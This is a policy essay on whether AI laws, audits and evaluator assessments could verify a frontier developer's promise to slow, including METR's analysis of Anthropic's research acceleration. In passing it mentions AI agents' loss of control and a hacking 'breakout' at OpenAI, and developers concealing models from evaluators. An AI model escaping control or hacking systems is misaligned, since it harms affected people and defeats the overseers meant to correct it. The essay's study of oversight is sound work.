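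This is a serious weakness, because a developer is most likely to withdraw its promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Model Republic argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that even a company that starts out caring about safety faces pressure to maximise profit, because it needs investors' money to stay at the frontier. A promise to slow would cost such a company more than most safety measures do.

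SB 53 therefore mainly gives a rival notice that the promise has ended, and the notice could come late. The 30-day deadline for publishing a changed framework appears to run from the date of the change. A developer could rewrite its framework on June 1, start training the same day and publish the new version on July 1. A cluster just large enough to be reportable under Biden's order could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time, so the run might be over before the rival learned of the change. The Attorney General could argue that a developer must obey the published version until it publishes another, which would close this gap, but the text doesn't settle the question.

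If a developer wanted its rivals to believe its promise, it could write a longer notice period into its framework, for example by stating that any weakening of the promise takes effect 90 days after publication. Starting a forbidden run on the day it announced the change would then violate the framework. A court might not enforce the 90 days, though, because the law lets developers modify their frameworks without waiting.

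SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so a developer that had agreed to deliver a new model to a federal agency by a fixed date might also argue that the contract overrode its promise to wait.

### What breaking the promise would cost

The penalty for each violation depends on its severity, up to a maximum of $1 million. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large developer, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. One with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that amount about every 10 minutes. The EU could fine the latter company up to $1.5 billion.

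The law does not explain how to count violations, so a long breach accompanied by several false statements could cost several million dollars. But a developer that thought it had a 50% chance of getting caught and paying ten maximum fines would expect to pay only $5 million. That is 1% of annual revenue for the smallest developer the law counts as large, and far less for the leading ones. If finishing a better model before a rival is worth more than that, the fines alone will not deter a bluff.

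Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so a rival that slowed because it believed the promise, and lost customers as a result, could not use SB 53 to collect them. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold do not face the penalties, even though the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to them too.

The Attorney General can also use older laws with stronger remedies. The caption of the November 2026 suit against OpenAI cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. The Attorney General accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).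 OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been open about its efforts to fix the problem.

If the state wins on those grounds, a developer that publicly promised to slow down but secretly raced might face more than a $1 million fine. A judge could order it to keep its promise or to give up the profits from the resulting model. The state would first have to find out what the developer was doing, and the OpenAI case suggests that this would be hard even with subpoenas. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state complains OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

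## New York, Illinois and the bills before Congress

New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's, and both take effect on January 1, 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template, with similar definitions and thresholds. New York adds a regulator that can write its own rules. Illinois adds an annual audit, which could make a developer's written promise to slow down more believable. The main bill in Congress would require similar audits nationally and let the government halt training in an emergency. It would not require developers to report their pace of development, and it could stop states from requiring them to.

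### New York's regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amended law requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer's New York documents will therefore add little to its Californian ones.

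Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Registration has opened, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer must register whether it is speeding up or slowing down, so the register can't be used to judge its pace.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

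The regulator's power to make rules could matter more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this power broad. The office must set up two reporting channels, one for incidents and the other presumably for summaries of risk from internal use, like California's. If so, it might be able to require each summary to include the date staff gained access to a model and the model's scores on a fixed set of tests, both of which California's summaries can omit. But a developer could challenge such a rule in court by arguing that the state was tracking its progress rather than managing catastrophic risk.

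### Illinois's audits

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Starting January 1, 2028, they must hire a third party every year to check whether they comply with the law's framework requirements (Wilson Sonsini).

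Another law firm, Akerman, points out that California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that a developer follows its own framework. It compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose information but leaves the public to judge it. An Illinois auditor likewise checks whether a developer keeps the commitments it chose for itself.

An auditor might still learn a good deal about a developer's pace. If a framework promises a risk assessment before staff use any new model widely, the auditor would need to know when the developer made each assessment and when wide use began. Those dates, collected for several models, could show how often the developer produced a new one. But the auditor is checking compliance, so a developer that had halved its pace and one that had doubled it could both pass. A clean audit of an ordinary framework is therefore about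 as likely if the developer has slowed as if it hasn't, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.

This changes if the framework contains a promise to slow, such as the rule against using a new model for AI research until 60 days after training. In the earlier example, 80% of developers that were slowing adopted this rule, and 10% of the others adopted it as a bluff. If an audit caught three-quarters of the bluffers, only 2.5% of the developers that weren't slowing would have both the rule and a clean audit. The likelihood ratio would rise from 8 to 32, and an observer who initially saw a 20% chance that the developer was slowing would raise that to 89%. That is enough even for a developer with three times as much to lose as to gain.

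The 75% detection rate is an assumption, and a developer could also keep its promise while racing in other ways. It might wait the full 60 days with each new model but spend twice as much compute on experiments, and it would pass every audit. Audits could also be slow to reveal a breach. If a developer broke the rule in February 2028, after its first audit that January, the breach might not come to light until January 2029.

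### Proposals for a federal law

Some federal proposals would make developers disclose information, while others would let somebody delay or block a model. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* calls only for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, without proposing either kind of measure. Its signatories include senior executives, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI responded that the world might eventually need to pace AI and that it hoped to help develop the tools, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

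Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the main bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the US House in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the sponsors. In October, Politico published a weaker draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, set out a more ambitious plan.

| Proposal | What developers or their evaluators would disclose | Who could delay or block a model |
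|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing specified | Nobody specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, audits, incidents and summaries of risk from internal use | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators' findings of imminent risk | The government, if it can show an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments and serious incidents | Government or licensed testers, along with fixed waiting periods and capability thresholds |

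### What the FRONTIER Act would reveal

The bill counts a frontier developer as "large" if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition would cover some investor-funded companies that California's $500 million revenue test misses, but a company with no revenue would still be exempt from most of the duties.

The bill would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary every three months of a risk assessment of their internal use of their models. This requirement is stricter than California's, because a developer would need an official's agreement to use a different schedule and officials would have to review every report. The bill also seems to assume that the developer has made an assessment, which California's law does not. But it does not require the summary to include dates, test scores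 or compute. Large developers would also have to register, but they would only have to give details of their offices, owners and contacts.

The bill's annual audit resembles Illinois's, but the text describes it in more detail. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to the records, staff and systems it needed, and would report any material departure from the framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A rival could therefore learn that a developer had broken a promise to slow, unless the developer redacted the relevant passage as a trade secret.

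Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, including for internal use, and report at least every six months. If the organization gave each new model the same tests, three reports would supply the dated measurements needed to detect a slowdown within about a year. The bill doesn't require such tests, but it directs the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for the assessments, so officials could perhaps require the tests without another act of Congress.

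The bill also defines incidents more broadly than California does. Loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was killed or injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 breakout within 72 hours. OpenAI would not automatically have had to mention the training pause that followed, although Commerce could require more information in these reports.

This bill would enforce a promise to slow more strongly than SB 53 does. Developers would have to follow their frameworks and could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A developer that ignored an entire 60-day wait could be fined up to $60 million, and a judge could order it to comply. As in California, however, a developer could change its framework first and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

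### The power to stop training

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke one could face up to ten years in prison.

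An order would normally also cover new models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by distilling the suspended model into a smaller one. Distillation is a gap in several laws that rely on compute thresholds.

A published order would be strong evidence that work on a particular model had stopped, because the penalties are severe. But the Secretary would not have to publish an order until it was final, so a rival might not hear about the suspension for six weeks. The developer could also move its researchers and chips to a model that the order didn't cover. The Secretary could use this power only if there were an imminent risk of a disaster on the scale that the bill defines, not merely because AI was improving too quickly.

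### Would federal law override the states?

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reports. These are the main duties in all three state laws. The ban on enforcing such laws suggests that the sponsors meant to displace these duties, though a state could argue that its existing duties are not "new". In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, promoted the bill as a uniform standard in place of fifty different sets of state rules.

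An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act's ban on state requirements has no expiry date. It covers required disclosures about a model's capabilities and training if they relate to catastrophic risk, so it would probably prevent New York from requiring dated test scores. Only the federal government could then require new reports on the pace of development, unless a state could justify them on other grounds.

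States would keep some influence. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers that broke the reporting rules. The bill would leave in place general state laws that do not target AI developers, so California could probably continue its unfair competition and public nuisance case against OpenAI. Illinois's law already makes some allowance for a federal one by letting companies comply through "equivalent" federal standards (MS Law Group, *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*).

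The bill is still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both houses. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that they could pass AI legislation but may face resistance from the White House.

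### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic's draft bill would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). None of these reported duties concerns the pace of development.

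Safety advocates objected mainly to how hard the draft would make it to block a model. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Under the draft, the government would first have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act also limits the government to one procedure for such risks, but it lets the Secretary issue a provisional order before making a full finding. Courts generally could not lift that order before a final one replaced it.

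The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that this wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, replied to critics that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he treats the choice to offer lawmakers such a weak starting point as a bad sign in itself.

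### Amodei's plan

Amodei's November plan goes much further. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five parts:

- risk assessments whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents
- mandatory tests by the government or licensed third parties, with the power to block releases and internal training
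- outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's
- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one
- capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have kept up

The first part would create a dated record of each model, released or not. If officials received the assessments, they could see how often a developer began a training run and how soon its staff started using the resulting model. They could still miss a postponement. Anthropic, for example, has moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. Under the plan it would file nothing until training began, so officials would see a longer interval between runs but wouldn't know that the company had planned a shorter one. No state law required Anthropic to reveal the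 delay either; Amodei chose to announce it.

The waiting period and the thresholds might produce better evidence than the disclosures. To enforce a 60-day wait, somebody would have to record when training ended and when researchers first used the model, and decide whether it was significantly more capable than the last one. A threshold would require measuring every developer's models on a common scale. Officials who kept those records could calculate a developer's pace from them, even if no law required developers to report it.

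Amodei's plan also treats federal law mainly as a minimum that states could exceed, a marked change from the preemption of state law in Anthropic's October draft. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes this approach in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Regulatory capture and other objections

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, has called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He argues that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller developers and favour richer ones, because the leading models use roughly 100 times as much compute (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). But Parekh says Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The objection is even weaker against the FRONTIER Act, whose compute threshold is ten times higher and whose main duties apply only after $1 billion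 of spending.

In September, Sacks told AI companies that they could slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline them (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it is not enough. Liability would also do little to help companies verify a slowdown, since a lawsuit usually forces a developer to hand over its records only after somebody has been harmed.

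In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different suspicion about Amodei's motives, noting that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. This suspicion leads Karpf to question whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei's answer is a law under which outside testers could overrule developers, including Anthropic.

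The charge of regulatory capture is more serious for licensing and approval rules, which can keep competitors out, than for a simple report on a developer's pace. Such a report could be about as light a burden as the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

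## How METR measured the pace of Anthropic's models

No law requires developers to report how fast their models are improving, but METR has measured this inside Anthropic. In an assessment published on November 5, 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. METR had unusually good access but was still quite uncertain about the figure.

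### What METR had access to

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took about 28 person-weeks, equivalent to two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

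Anthropic gave METR internal measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area of training, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this material, which also includes Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and its forecasts for a future model. METR also saw data on headcount and staff's use of AI.

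METR worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees, which let METR put a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

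### From test scores to a rate

METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score. The index jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

The acceleration is the ratio of two slopes:

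acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's models recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before. dprkay (2026), a commenter who replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. Anthropic made roughly as much progress in the last year as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate.

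The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to space the scale. The spacing can affect whether progress appears to accelerate. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 115 and 144. The annual gain rises from 15 points to 29, so the pace has almost doubled. If an analyst then decides that the hardest tasks are closer in difficulty to the others than the index assumed, the third score might fall to 130. The models would still be in the same order, but the gain would be 15 points in both years.

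METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

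METR based its overall judgement of "around twice" partly on evidence it could not publish. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and not everyone on the team agreed with the central estimate. The evidence that Anthropic sped up at all is considerably stronger than the evidence that it sped up by a factor of two.

### A jump, a new slope or a slow start

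Newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. They also make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue this. dprkay fits the same data with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old slope.

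Another objection is that the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR published its assessment, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Developers train these with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's scores show a similar acceleration in late 2025, but none in 2024. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit a year later.

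METR acknowledges that a slow baseline could exaggerate the acceleration, and the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation. But this mostly affects why Anthropic sped up and whether it will keep speeding up. A slow baseline would not change the answer for a rival that wanted to know whether Anthropic was moving faster than in 2024.

METR thinks AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, though that figure is a subjective guess. It thinks other factors probably played a large role earlier, in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. One researcher told METR that AI now let staff try ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

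Employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is compatible with the company's overall pace only doubling. Cotra reasons that if compute is growing no faster than before, better methods have to arrive 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. In Cotra's simple model of research, that requires researchers to be about 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement between the two figures may be partly luck.

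### Why Anthropic redacted the evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measures of training, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

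Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on X, according to Brinsa. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

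Competition is a convincing reason to withhold some of the evidence. If Anthropic revealed which part of training had produced most of its recent gains, a competitor could move its researchers to that part. If Anthropic described its bottlenecks, competitors could work out which problems to solve first. The argument is much weaker for withholding the rate of algorithmic progress alone. A competitor would learn that a certain improvement was possible, which might encourage it, but it would still have to find out how to achieve it.

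OpenAI soon accepted a similar disadvantage. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) contains OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its models predict text, which give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes its own curve of pretraining loss, the same measure in another form. METR had seen pretraining measurements during its assessment, so Anthropic may have published in December something it had redacted a month earlier.

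Anthropic also let METR publish index scores for unreleased models under labels such as "Model 2". Those scores contributed to the estimate of 1.9 but did not reveal how Anthropic had built the models. A developer that wanted to show that it had slowed could do the same. However, its redactions would still protect its commercial lead as well as the public, and outsiders could not easily tell which purpose each one served.

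METR's independence also affects how far readers can rely on its judgement. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### The August risk report

In August, Anthropic wrote in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR used the private figures to calculate the acceleration implied by one of the company's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been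 more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of this kind. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it gave readers the impression that the company was safely below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

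This was the second time METR had found fault with one of these reports. METR (2026) had reviewed the February edition and agreed that the risk was very low, but did not agree that Anthropic's evidence showed this. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

None of the AI laws in force in August appears to have required Anthropic to publish such a report. Anthropic published it under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. The company may have had to send California a confidential summary of the same assessment, but the law would not have required that summary to include the figure of 1.97. California also bans materially false or misleading statements, but that ban would be hard to apply to a company that rounded its honest central estimate.

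### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on a form called an S-1, before it offers shares to the public. Anthropic said in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra's summary of the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI.

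Anthropic amended the S-1 on November 10 to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks METR's findings already show that Anthropic has met the threshold. The two positions differ more than they seem to, because Anthropic did not tell investors that its current models had doubled its pace.

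Investors can sue a company over false statements in an S-1, which gives it a reason to be careful. But the company is also trying to sell shares, and rapid progress attracts buyers. An admission there that progress had slowed would be more persuasive than a claim that it had accelerated, because the admission would go against the company's interest.

An S-1 also contains audited accounts, normally with income statements for the last three years. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense, and securities rules require it to describe major spending commitments. For a frontier developer, these commitments would include long contracts for chips and data centres. Investors would probably find out if the developer cancelled those contracts.

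Research spending is a poor measure of pace, though. The total can combine salaries, experiments and training runs, and the rules do not require a company to separate them or to state how many chip-hours it bought. If the price of compute falls by a third, the same spending buys 50% more of it. Spending also doesn't measure what researchers achieve with that compute, and METR found that the change at Anthropic was not in training compute.

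### Which of METR's inputs the laws require

Most of what METR used falls outside the reporting laws. In the table, "the code" is the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter is voluntary.

| Input | What METR had | What AI laws or the code require |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for successive models on a common scale | Index scores, including for unreleased models | Results of risk tests for released models (the code); summaries of risk assessments at release (California) |
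| Date when staff gained access to each model | Yes | Nothing |
| Training compute | Figures for each area of training | A total for each released model, on request, and an advance estimate for the most capable (EU) |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning measurements | Yes | Nothing |
| Rate of algorithmic progress | Estimates, which Anthropic redacted | A description of major new methods (the code) |
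| Number of staff | Yes | Nothing |
| Use of AI in research | Usage data, polls and company analyses | A high-level description (the code) |
| Forecasts for the next model | Yes, but Anthropic redacted details | Forecasts of the next risk tier (the code) |
| Interviews with researchers | About fifteen | Nothing |
| Division of compute between capabilities and safety | No, because Anthropic dropped the check | Nothing |

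Training compute is the only input in the table that a binding law requires developers to report as a number. An official with complete and accurate compute figures for Anthropic would still have missed the acceleration, because METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause it. The official could also miss a slowdown caused by worse luck in research or less use of AI.

Test results under the EU's code would be more useful. nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic's acceleration is visible in public scores alone, so an official with the results for released models might have noticed it. But without results for the internal models, the official would have found it harder to rule out a single jump. Any delay before release could also distort the measured rate if the official didn't know when staff got access.

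### Would the same method detect slowing?

With enough data, METR's method should detect a large slowdown. Its confidence interval runs from about a fifth below the central estimate to almost half above it. Suppose an evaluator made a similar assessment, with proportionally the same errors, a year after a developer halved its pace. The new pace would be 0.5 times the old one, with an interval from about 0.4 to 0.74, so the evaluator could be fairly confident that the developer had slowed. If the developer had cut its pace by only a quarter, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.1, so the evaluator could not rule out that the pace was unchanged.

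An evaluator would need much longer than a few months to be sure that a developer had slowed. At 29 points a year, a developer's best model improves by about 7.3 points in three months. At half that pace it improves by 3.6, and the shortfall is the same as if the developer had kept its pace but finished its next model six and a half weeks late. A one-off jump could also cause a false alarm, because a return to the ordinary pace would look like a slowdown if the evaluator had drawn a trend line through the jump.

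Tests are more likely to show a false slowdown than a false acceleration. When models approach the top score on a benchmark, further improvement barely changes the result, and Anthropic's benchmarks are getting closer to that point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An evaluator who saw scores level off would have to add harder tests before concluding that the developer had slowed.

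Pretraining loss has less of this ceiling problem, but on its own it can be badly misleading. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Someone who saw only that curve might have concluded that OpenAI had nearly stopped making progress, when it was getting large gains from post-training. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

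Loss has since become more informative about OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A return to the old rate would suggest that pretraining progress had slowed, but the developer could still be improving its models through reinforcement learning. An evaluator would need both kinds of measurement, as METR had at Anthropic.

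Data on the use of AI in research might reveal a change in pace earlier. In Cotra's model, AI has to make researchers more and more productive to maintain the faster pace, because good ideas become harder to find. If the productivity gain stopped growing, progress should start to slow before many new models had been released. But the available measures of this gain are mostly surveys and polls, and METR found even Anthropic's more formal survey weak.

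Concealment is a more serious problem for measuring a slowdown than for measuring an acceleration. If Anthropic had hidden its best internal model from METR, METR would probably have underestimated the acceleration but still correctly concluded that Anthropic had sped up. An evaluator checking a developer's claim to have slowed could wrongly confirm it if the developer had sped up and hidden its best model. METR's reliance on records and scores that Anthropic supplied was therefore less risky here than it would be in an assessment meant to reassure a rival.

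To rule out a hidden model, an evaluator would need a complete list of large training runs and some way to account for the developer's chips. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have helped. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion on it.

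## What the reports would show for four hypothetical developers

An evaluator with as much access as METR had could probably tell whether a developer had halved its pace. An official with only the reports the laws require would find this much harder, because a developer that hasn't slowed can file much the same reports as one that has.

Suppose that four American developers are identical at the end of 2026. Each sells a flagship model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what the leading models use. Each has been doubling its training compute and tripling its algorithmic efficiency every year, and plans to start a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in May 2027. In February 2027 their plans diverge:

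- Developer A halves the compute it uses for research and training, compared with 2026. Its new run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Developer B carries out the run as planned and uses the new model in its own research, but releases nothing all year.
- Developer C cancels the run. It carries out ten runs of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, four to train small new models and six to give its flagship more post-training. It also uses AI much more in its research.
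- Developer D trains a new model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the same as last year, and relies on better methods to improve it.

The yearly doubling is a moderate assumption. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

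All four developers are large enough for SB 53 to cover them and have signed the EU's code. Suppose also that the Commerce Department had finalised its proposed rule and the rule was still in force.

None of the four developers buys fewer chips. Gan models a developer that divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research, and whose total compute doubles every six months whether or not it slows. At full speed, it spends half its compute on capability research. If A started with that split and halved its capability research compute while its total compute quadrupled, capability research's share would fall from 50% to about 6%. A could use most of the rest to serve customers, and its data centres would grow as fast as everyone else's.

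### How far each developer has slowed

B has not slowed. Its training compute doubles and its efficiency triples, so its effective compute grows sixfold, as it did before. In this hypothetical, C's small runs and extra post-training improve its models as much as the cancelled run would have.

Whether D has slowed depends on how fast its efficiency improves, and published estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. It also lists a 2024 estimate of threefold a year for pretraining alone. At that rate, D's 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027 is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026.

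A's efficiency improves more slowly than D's because A has halved its research compute. In Gan's model, the pace of progress depends on the square root of research compute, so halving it cuts the pace by about 30%. If efficiency responds the same way, A's efficiency grows about 2.2-fold (3 to the power 0.71) instead of threefold. Since A has also halved its training compute, its effective compute is 1.1 times last year's.

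The same calculation for other rates gives the following growth in effective compute from 2026 to 2027:

| Yearly efficiency growth without cuts to research | Training compute doubles (B) | Training compute stays constant (D) | Research and training compute halve (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 2× | 0.8× |
| 3× | 6× | 3× | 1.1× |
| 10× | 20× | 10× | 2.5× |
| 50× | 100× | 50× | 8× |

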